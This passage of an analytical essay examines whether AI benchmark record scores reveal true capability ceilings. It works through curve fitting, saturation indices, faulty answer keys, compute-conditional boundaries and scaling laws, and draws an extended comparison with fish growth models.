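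For each benchmark, Krakauer fits a straight line and two S-shaped curves to the running maximum. The logistic curve rises fastest halfway between its lower and upper plateaus. The Gompertz curve starts to slow earlier, about 37% of the way up, and then takes longer to level off. Krakauer picks the curve with the lowest AIC, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises by 2 points for every fitted parameter. Each S-curve has four parameters and the line has two.

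| Benchmark | Record scores fitted | Curve chosen | Fitted asymptote | AIC of the better S-curve minus AIC of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7 | Logistic | 94% | −1.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 8 | Logistic | 92% | −12.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 10 | Gompertz | 104% | −2.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | Line | – | +0.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | Line | – | +7.5 |

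A negative number in the last column favours an S-curve, but analysts usually treat a difference of less than about 2 as weak evidence. For MMLU, the fit with a plateau at 94% and the fit with no plateau differ by 1.1. Only GPQA Diamond shows strong evidence of a bend.

Even that evidence is doubtful with so few points. For small samples, statisticians usually add a correction to the AIC:

2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

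Here n is the number of points and k is the number of parameters, including one for the size of the random errors. With the 7 points for MMLU, the correction adds 60 to the AIC of an S-curve and 8 to that of a line. With the 8 points for GPQA Diamond, it adds 30 and 6. After the correction, the line wins on all five benchmarks. (The result for GPQA Diamond is the least secure, since leaving the error term out of k would keep the S-curve slightly ahead.)

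A straight line can't be right for long either. Across all the models in Krakauer's data, MATH scores rose by about 34 points a year, and a percentage can't rise that fast for more than three years. The records had to slow down at some point, but seven to ten records are too few to show where.

The HumanEval asymptote of 104% is impossible because no model can score above 100%. Krakauer reads it as a sign that the benchmark had not yet saturated, which seems sensible. Capping the curve at 100% would rule out impossible scores, but the fit would probably settle at the cap, and the estimate would then come from the scoring scale instead of the data. The MMLU asymptote of 94% comes from the same procedure with fewer data points, and it looks more believable mostly because a model could get that score.

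The GPQA Diamond curve also spans a change in how models work. Krakauer divides the period into four parts, the last of which starts in September 2024 with models that reason at length before they answer. The single smooth curve is fitted to scores from before and after that change, so the 92% at which it levels off isn't an estimate of the ceiling for either kind of model.

Krakauer fits all the available scores, leaving no later ones to test the asymptotes against. An analyst could instead have fitted the curves to scores up to mid-2024 and compared them with scores from the next 18 months. A later score just above the asymptote would not prove it wrong, because records are partly luck. On a test of 200 questions, for example, a model with a true accuracy of 92% could easily score 94%, but a score of 98% would be much harder to explain by luck.

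### The record as its own ceiling

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks to find out why some stop separating the best models sooner than others. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to its ceiling, and stagnated if the scores are alike but not close to the ceiling.

This definition requires a ceiling. They don't want to assume it is 100%, so they use the highest observed score as an "empirical proxy for the ceiling".

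Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance could produce. For a benchmark with n questions, a best score of s1 and a fifth-best score of s5, both written as fractions, they calculate it as follows:

1. Estimate the standard error of the gap: SE = √[(s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)) / √n].
2. Divide the gap by the standard error: R = (s1 − s5) / SE.
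3. The index is e^(−R²). It is 1 if the scores are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best score was 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The standard error is √[(0.0079 + 0.0177) / 22.4] = 0.034, so R is 0.010 / 0.034 = 0.30 and the index is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call an index high if it is at least 0.7 and very high if it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7 and 14 of those reached 0.9.

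The usual standard error would divide by n in step 1 instead of √n. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest ones would otherwise hardly ever look saturated. The next table shows five of their examples recalculated with the usual standard error.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between best and fifth-best | Published index | Index with the usual standard error |
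|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

MATH-500 drops from "very high" to "low", even though its top scores are the same. Across the whole set, Akhtar and colleagues report that the change hardly affects the ranking of the benchmarks (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stay in the same category. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

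The formula also partly explains one of their main findings, that benchmarks with more questions are less saturated. If MATH-500 had 2,000 questions and the same scores, its index would be 0.84 instead of 0.92. They found a weaker pattern with age. About 43% of benchmarks from the past two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant.

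If the record is used as the ceiling, the best model is at the ceiling by definition, and any model with a similar score is near it. The index then measures only how similar the top scores are, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. The top models were bunched at about 79% on LiveBench, which mixes several kinds of task, and were above 98% on MATH-500, yet LiveBench has the higher index.

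Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe LiveBench as a case of stagnation, meaning that models have stopped improving without mastering the tasks. They write that advances in model design, training or evaluation may raise scores above such a plateau, and that benchmarks have started separating models again after new kinds of model appeared. They concede that it is often hard to tell saturation from stagnation, because reliable estimates of the true ceiling are rare.

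Their "ceiling" is therefore just the current record. The best score in the original GPQA paper, from November 2023, was GPT-4's 38.8%, and the record in Akhtar and colleagues' data is 87.7%. For MATH, the best score was 6.9% in 2021, and the record on the 500-problem version is 99.2%. Ceilings set at those first records would have been too low by about 49 points for GPQA and 92 for MATH. The index might not have labelled either benchmark saturated at the start, though, since it also depends on the fifth-best score.

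### A ceiling for a stated budget

Zhang and colleagues' capability boundary is a ceiling for a given amount of computing in initial training. They estimate it using thousands of open-weight models, which anyone can download, from a public leaderboard that tested them all the same way.

They describe the boundary as an S-curve:

q(z) = y0 + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The curve starts near y0 and levels off at y0 + L, which they cap at 100%. They also require β to be at least zero, so the curve can't fall as computing increases.

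An ordinary fit would put the curve through the middle of the scores. To put it near the top, Zhang and colleagues use unequal penalties. A model above the curve costs 0.98 times its distance from the curve, and a model below costs 0.02 times its distance. Raising the curve slightly saves 0.98 for each model above it and costs 0.02 for each model below it. These balance when 2% of the models are above the curve, which makes it an estimate of the 98th percentile. (The actual penalty is a slightly smoothed version of this.)

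Using the 98th percentile makes the estimate much less sensitive to a single exceptional model. If 1,000 models used the same amount of computing and the best one improved from 80% to 95%, the record would rise by 15 points but the 98th percentile would stay the same. In fisheries, by contrast, one unusually large fish can raise L_max or a Powell-Wetherall estimate a lot.

The estimated boundary for models trained with 10^24 operations is 83% on IFEval (which tests whether models follow precise instructions), 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 42% on GPQA.

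Zhang and colleagues then test the boundaries on later models. They divide the leaderboard into four periods, one up to June 2024 and then three quarterly periods up to March 2025. They fit a boundary to each of the first three periods and calculate the share of models from the next period that score at or below it. To avoid extrapolating, they use only amounts of computing that occur in both periods. If the boundary still holds, the share should be about 98%.

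It was within 2 points of that on four of the six benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and MUSR (reasoning about long stories). On the hardest MATH problems, the boundary kept rising, and too many later models scored above it. The boundary for IFEval also shifted, but by less.

A share within 2 points of 98% is good evidence that a boundary isn't too low, but not that it isn't too high. If the boundary were 100% everywhere, every model would score at or below it, and the share would be only 2 points above its target. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the average penalty, which grows as the curve moves further above the models. The penalty was stable on the same four benchmarks.

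They also compared the S-curve with a single number that ignored computing and with a more flexible curve. Averaged over all six benchmarks and three comparisons, the S-curve missed the 98% target by 2.2 points on later models, the single number by 3.6, and the more flexible curve by 2.4. Knowing how much computing went into a model therefore helps, but making the curve more flexible does not.

A further test covered about 2,400 open-weight models that were released between April 2024 and March 2026 and were not on the leaderboard. The boundaries fitted to leaderboard models were still above the best scores in this group on most benchmarks. The main exception was again MATH, where the boundary had risen mostly for models trained with a lot of compute.

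Estimating the boundary doesn't require testing every model. Zhang and colleagues found that about 20% of the full evaluation budget usually gave nearly the same boundary if they chose models across the whole range of compute. For GPQA and MUSR, 5% was enough. A large sample from a narrow range would be less useful, just as you can't learn much about how old fish grow by measuring hundreds of young ones.

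These results are a good argument for conditional ceilings, which state the method and budget they apply to. Later scores can prove such a ceiling wrong, as happened with MATH. If a few too many models exceed it, analysts can fit a new boundary. Zhang and colleagues expect to need one when someone finds a much better training method.

The conditions also limit what the boundary can show. The 42% on GPQA is less than half the 87.7% that Akhtar and colleagues list for GPQA Diamond. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the questions and testing set-ups differ, but a boundary that holds for one group of models doesn't limit all models. Because every model in the study took the same tests, the boundary wouldn't reflect gains from better tools or more attempts.

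The estimate also depends on what the analyst holds fixed. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated the attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that determine its size. Between the start and end of their data, that score rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. So the MMLU-Pro boundary looked stable for a fixed amount of computing but not for a fixed model size. One likely reason is that developers trained later models of the same size on much more data, which takes more computing. The two analyses also cover different periods, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

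### Records that later models passed

Some well-known records rose so quickly that they would soon have passed any ceiling set near them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. In March 2025, Todd estimated that if existing trends continued, models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September 2026.

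Todd's figure assumed that progress would continue and was not meant as a ceiling. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, yet the figure was 62 points too low. A plateau fitted to the scores of early 2025 would have been exceeded unless it was at 94% or higher. In Todd's comparison, the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but most people's forecasts were too low, including those of superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

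Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from a much lower starting point. The index gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, 3D design and video animation, and measures how often reviewers judge their work at least as good as a professional's. According to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), an automatically generated Chinese news brief, the best score was 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025. The record later rose to 4.17%, and in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting.

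The record rose by about 1.7 points a month from October to July and by nearly 6 points a month from July to November. If progress follows a logistic curve that starts near zero, it must level off above 80%, because a logistic curve speeds up only until its midpoint and this one was still speeding up at 41%. The scores don't show where the curve will start to slow, so any plateau fitted to them would be mostly a guess.

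This record also depends heavily on one model. In Anthropic's comparison, two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. If testers had run only those two, the record would have been half as high and the recent acceleration would have largely disappeared.

A test that models either pass or fail can give even less warning. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network, which had no active defenders, in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, so a curve fitted to its results would have been flat at zero.

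These cases show that later models can far exceed a record, but not how often that happens, because a jump from 2.5% to 41.3% is more likely to make news than a record that barely changes for a year. The tests by Zhang and colleagues are less prone to this bias because they chose the benchmarks and counted the later models whether or not the boundary held.

### Plateaus that lasted, and one that ended

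The best evidence of a lasting plateau comes from the same study. For most of the six benchmarks, boundaries fitted to models released by March 2025 were still above the best scores of open-weight models released up to a year later. These plateaus apply to a given amount of training compute, and developers could still get higher scores by using more.

Other cases, where scores bunched together or fell short of a standard, are harder to interpret. The bunching at 79% on LiveBench comes from a single snapshot, so it can't show how long scores had been at that level. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the top two models on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. This is good evidence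 that a high benchmark ranking doesn't guarantee good work, but one round of testing can't show whether progress on such tasks has stopped.

Results from forecasting tournaments cover a longer period. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of AI forecasting bots with a team of professional forecasters on the same questions. A score of 0 means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's scores:

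| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots made no visible progress over the first four tournaments, and their score in the fourth was the worst. Someone who fitted a trend in mid-2025 might have concluded that AI forecasting had stalled well below professional level. By spring 2026 the gap had almost disappeared.

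Unlike a running maximum, this score can fall, and it depends on the questions and on how well the professionals do. Some of the apparent decline in early 2025 may therefore have been chance. Neither the professionals' lead in summer 2026 nor the bots' improvement since spring was statistically significant. Two tournaments are too few to tell whether the bots have levelled off near professional level or are still improving.

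Even the apparent level depends on which bots the team includes. The summer score of −0.3 came from a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the same professionals, slightly worse than the bot team's score two years earlier.

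## Limits that belong to the test and not to the model

A record score can also stop rising because it has reached the test's maximum. Researchers can measure a record fish with a longer ruler, but a percentage score can't go above 100, however much the models improve.

Faulty questions lower that limit. If the answer key is wrong on 60 of 1,000 questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94%. To score higher, a model would have to give some of the same wrong answers as the key, either by luck or because it learned them from training data that contained the answers. A score of 97% would require matching at least 30 of the 60 errors. Random guessing among four options would match about 15, so luck alone would be unlikely to explain that score.

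### How many questions are faulty

MMLU's answer key has an error rate of about 6.7%, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), so a perfect model would score about 93%. Krakauer's fitted curve for MMLU levels off at 94%, which may reflect the errors in the answer key. However, the curve is fitted to only seven record scores, so the match could be a coincidence.

High scores also limit how many errors a test's answer key can contain. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a best score of 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra. Unless that model was lucky or had learned the errors, no more than about 4% of the test's 198 answers can be wrong. The score is also above the 92% at which Krakauer's curve for this benchmark levels off. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because it is saturated, according to the company's *GPQA Diamond* page. The top three models on that page come from different companies,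 and first and third place are one and a half questions apart.

Humanity's Last Exam has more serious problems. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation of an answer, which doesn't affect scores. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on the questions where the wording or the answer changed, and from 33% to 43% on the whole text-only test. Dividing the second gain by the first suggests that about a quarter of the questions had a fault that could affect the score.

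Zhai and colleagues used AI models to help find and repair the faults, so the new answers may favor what models tend to say. But a separate check, reported in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), also found incorrect or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from the exam.

Coding tests can fail a correct program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because an earlier model, o3, did not solve them consistently. Of these, 82 (about 59%) had serious flaws. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks by honest work, the maximum score would be about 84%. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and a limit this close could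 explain much of that slowdown.

The score was also partly inflated. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth about 6 points. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of the original tasks or fixes from memory. Faulty tests lower the score and memorised answers raise it, and the total doesn't show the size of either effect.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task whose description specifies one space but whose hidden test requires two. An independent audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, found that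 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

The best model scored 80.3%, although 30% of the tasks are broken. Even if it passed all of the other 70%, it must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, and a model may guess or remember a requirement that the task doesn't state. Subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100% therefore gives a reliable ceiling only if every fault makes an otherwise correct model lose the point.

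An estimate of the error rate can also be too high. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be safe. That assumption implies a maximum score of 90%, but models had reached 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI was planning to correct errors as it found them, so the later models may have taken a version of the test with fewer errors.

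### How a flat score can hide rising ability

Even a test with no faults can hide progress. The S-shaped link between capability and score in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises. Suppose capability starts at 0 and rises by one unit a year. The table shows the scores on two tests with α = 1. The easy test has a difficulty of 0 and wrong answer keys for 6% of its questions. The hard test has a difficulty of 5 and no faults.

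| Year | Capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 47% | 1% |
| 2 | 2 | 83% | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 92% | 27% |
| 6 | 6 | 94% | 73% |

In the last two years, scores rise by less than 2 points on the easy test and by 46 points on the hard one. A curve fitted to the easy test would level off at about 94%. That curve would describe the test correctly, but the models are still improving as fast as before.

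Small errors in a score also matter more near the top. On a fault-free test, one point corresponds to 0.04 units of capability at 50% and 0.21 units at 95%, so the same amount of luck makes the capability estimate about five times as uncertain at 95% as at 50%.

The curve is just as flat at the bottom, so the difficulty of new benchmarks is hard to estimate. The paper warns that its estimates for the newest ones are probably somewhat too high, because few models do well on them.

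Under the equation, a low score alone doesn't determine how far a model is below the test's difficulty. A model that scores 2% could be 1.9 units below if α is 2, or 7.8 units below if α is 0.5. At one unit of progress a year, models would reach 50% in about two years in the first case and eight in the second. Only higher scores can show which value of α is right.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index can say about a limit

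Because the method puts all benchmarks on one scale, it can track progress even after models get near the maximum score on any one of them. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, similar to the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, which is why GPT-5 scored about 2.7 on the original scale and 150 on the index.

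A flat index would be better evidence of a real slowdown than a flat score on one test, provided that models could still score higher on some of the benchmarks. But the index can't be used to estimate where progress will end, because its equation has no term for a limit on capability. If a model got full marks on every benchmark, any sufficiently high capability would fit its scores. The method would give a finite estimate only because it penalises extreme values.

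A single index can also hide a plateau in one skill. Claude models scored higher than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on GeoBench, which includes images. If progress on images stopped while coding improved, the index could keep rising.

The choice of tests can affect the measured trend. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that people design new benchmarks to separate the models they currently have. The index began to rise faster in 2024, when the first models that reason at length appeared. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared around the same time, and they separated models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The essay suggests that this change could explain some of the apparent acceleration, though it calls the evidence far from conclusive. A change in the tests could presumably create an apparent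 slowdown too.

### When the tasks are too short

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The measure has no maximum, but any set of tasks used to estimate it has a longest task.

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval that extended up to 60 hours. It had succeeded at over 80% of the tasks, leaving few hard enough to show where it would start to fail. Fitting a growth curve to a catch with hardly any old fish presents much the same problem.

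Some evaluators argued at the time that benchmarks were becoming less useful as upper bounds on what models could do. Arguing that a model is safe because it fails a test requires a test it still fails, and such tests were becoming scarce and expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Models might also master the tasks before the test was ready. These evaluators argued that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities.

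That date is a guess, but the statistical problem is real. The 60-hour upper bound is five times the best estimate, and narrowing the interval much would require adding long tasks rather than repeating the short ones.

### Measuring past the test ceiling

One way to get more out of a saturated test is to look at how models reach their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tried this with past models and benchmarks. For each half-year, the researchers selected the questions that the three strongest models from the previous half-year had all answered correctly. They then used transcripts of newer models answering these questions correctly to try to predict how well those models would do on harder ones.

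The best method used an AI judge to compare pairs of transcripts. Across 16 models, its average squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. That is a 5.3-fold reduction, but the typical error, measured as the square root, fell from about 1.2 to 0.5, or by a bit more than half. The baseline was easy to beat because it assumed every new model had the average capability of the older ones. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity, but not in mathematics or science.

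The method failed in early 2025 on a new kind of model, when judges underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the squared error, but it was still much higher than for other models. Transcripts can therefore reveal differences that don't show up in a saturated score, but they may be least reliable when models improve suddenly.

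Another approach is to remove the cap on the score. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) sets 69 mathematical construction problems, such as building the largest possible network under certain rules. A computer checks each answer and divides its size or quality by that of a reference solution. In one problem, GPT-6 Astra built a valid network with 203 points. The best published network has 364, so the score was 0.56. A valid network with more than 364 points would have scored above 1.

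The overall score is the average times 100. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 91.9. With code and web access, it scored 143 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 180.

No model beat any of the 30 published records in the exam, so the totals above 100 don't mean that the models had overtaken mathematicians. Those totals came from the other 39 problems, for which Zhang generated the reference solutions with standard algorithms. These solutions may be weaker than published work. On one of the 39, GPT-6 Astra's answer was nine times as large as the reference, so it counted as much as nine answers that matched their references.

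Even without a cap on scores, some problems have proven upper bounds. For one of them, the bound is 11.6 times the size of the best published solution. Nobody knows how much of that gap better solutions could close, but the scoring would credit any improvement within it.

### High scores and consistency

A score near the ceiling can also make models look more reliable than they are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered each question six times, and the researchers used these answers to estimate how often it would get all 16 answers right if it answered each variant in a group four times.

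The top five models scored 96–98% on a single try but averaged only 85.8% on this stricter measure. The single-try score isn't enough to predict the stricter one, which also depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose two models both score 97%. If one has a 3% chance of error on every answer, it will get all 16 answers in a group right only 61% of the time. If the other always fails the same 3% of questions and never fails the rest, it will pass at least 88% of the groups. GPT-6.2 Astra was closer to the second pattern. It scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter measure, whereas evenly spread errors would have given about 70%.

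The stricter measure also separates models that score similarly on a single try. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency. But low consistency isn't evidence of a low capability ceiling, since each of the top five models could answer at least one variant in every group.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these figures don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Human raters got 90.8% of the original versions right, but they tried each question only once, so the figures also don't show that people are more consistent than models.

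### No natural unit of ability

Whether progress is levelling off can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a model's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every year. In a simple version of METR's curve, a model with a horizon of h hours completes a task of t hours with probability h/(h + t). The table shows the same progress on three scales.

| Year | Time horizon | Doublings since the start | Score on two-hour tasks |
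|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 2 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 hours | 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 16 hours | 4 | 89% |
| 5 | 32 hours | 5 | 94% |

Progress speeds up in the second column, stays constant in the third and slows in the fourth. Real measurements show the same difference. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a steady gain of 0.55 capability units a year corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by about 7.6 each year.

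*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that none of these scales is the true one. A student who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four. Time horizons have a real zero and a familiar unit, but treating hours as units of ability leads to odd conclusions. The step from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with 719, would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. In doublings, that step is 1.3, compared with more than eight from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5's.

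Some evidence of a limit is still meaningful despite this objection. The scales in the table all put the models in the same order, so if models stopped improving altogether, scores would go flat on every scale. But a gradual slowdown can appear on one scale and not on another, and a fitted asymptote depends on that kind of slowdown.

Fish growth also looks different when biologists measure weight instead of length, but as a fish's length approaches 100 cm, its weight approaches a limit too. In the table, by contrast, the corresponding time horizon grows without limit as the score approaches 100%.

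## Where AI models differ from fish, and what else could show a limit

The fish in a catch come from a population whose growth is roughly stable. A cod that hatches this year will grow much like one that hatched ten years ago, so one curve can describe both. AI models lack this stability because developers build each new one to outperform the last.

The pace of development changes too. AP (2026) reported in November an independent monitoring group's estimate that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. AI now does part of that work, whereas fish do not redesign their next generation. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, though code volume is a crude measure of progress.

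A fish's growth slows as it nears its asymptotic length, but gains from one AI model to the next have no comparable relationship to the distance from a fixed limit. This difference strengthens the warning from fisheries, because an analyst who fits an S-curve to record scores assumes in advance that they will level off.

### Few models, built to break records

A catch may contain thousands of fish, while Krakauer's dataset has 39 models. Those models are also related, since developers reuse each other's published methods and train on much of the same text. Ten models built the same way are closer to one independent sample than to ten. If they all stop at the same level, the cause may be the shared method, which is another reason not to treat the best score so far as a ceiling.

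AI developers try to beat the record, so a long stall despite serious attempts would be much better evidence of a limit than a stall in fish records. After 1,000 fish, the next ten have only a 1% chance of including a longer one, so ten shorter fish are almost no evidence of a limit. Suppose instead that ten developers each build a model that would have an even chance of beating the record if no limit were near. If those chances were independent, all ten would fail only about once in 1,000 times.

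The evidence would be weaker if the developers shared a method, and it wouldn't show what caused the limit. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes Grok 4, which had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not much better than smaller rivals. Some people suspected it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

### What age and mortality would mean for a model

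A fish gets longer as it ages, but a finished model stays the same until someone trains it further, so its release date is a poor substitute for age. A curve of record scores by date compares different models, which makes it more like a list of the largest fish caught each year than a growth curve.

Training compute is a better match because the same model improves as compute accumulates over a training run, as the reinforcement learning curves of Khatri and colleagues show.

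Fish mortality has no good counterpart in AI models. Companies retire old models, but the scores remain on record, and a retired model would not have improved by staying in service. Stopping a training run early lowers the best score, much as an early death keeps a fish short. But the share of fish that reach a given length depends on a steady ratio of death rate to growth rate, and no such ratio determines when a company ends a training run. A simpler approach is to drop the parallel and ask how much computing each model received.

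Models that developers keep private do resemble fish that escape the net, because a record based on public models leaves them out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that an internal OpenAI model predicts text better than any model the company has released.

AI researchers also have an advantage over biologists, who usually measure a caught fish once. AI researchers can run copies of a model at many budgets, much as a chemist can raise the pressure of a gas until a surface holds no more of it. In *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves*, Navabi and Takoudis (2026) always take one measurement at the largest input, "so the plateau is observed and need not be assumed". In their simulations, twenty measurements were enough to recover five kinds of curve with an error smaller than the measurement noise.

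This works only if the largest input tested is well past the point where the curve levels off. Similarly, the largest *Anolis* lizard is a good guide to full size because some adults have nearly reached it. Testers can sometimes meet this condition for one model and one set-up, but not for AI in general, because there is no largest input to try.

### How better algorithms move a ceiling set by compute

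A ceiling for a fixed amount of compute, like the boundaries of Zhang and colleagues, can rise when developers find better ways to use that compute. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Anthropic has not published how much each new algorithm contributed.

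In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained much smaller models, combining training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For models trained with 10^19 operations, better data had the same effect as 12.0 times more compute, and better recipes the same effect as 3.7 times more. If the two gains multiply, a 2025 model could match a 2019 model with about one forty-fourth of the compute.

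To see what this does to a ceiling, suppose that the boundary on some benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(25 − z))

where z is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. At 10^24 operations the boundary is 27%. A 44-fold gain in efficiency has the same effect as raising z by 1.64, which lifts the boundary at 10^24 operations to 66%. The compute is the same as before, but the old ceiling is now 39 points too low.

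Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements do little at small scale and more as compute increases. In Davidson's invented example, one technique saves 10% of the compute at 10^20 operations but has the same effect as quadrupling the compute at 10^25. An experiment at 10^19 operations could therefore miss much of the progress at the frontier.

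Lawmakers face the same problem when they use compute to decide which models to regulate. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, so it may not cover some highly capable models trained more efficiently. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25.

### The constant term in scaling laws

Another kind of evidence about limits comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that researchers measure the model's error, called the loss, by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave each correct token and averaging the results. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor has a loss of 0.

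Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. A common version is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five values from training runs. As N and D increase, the last two terms shrink toward zero and the loss approaches E. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) describes E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data. No model can be sure which name a novelist will choose for a new character.

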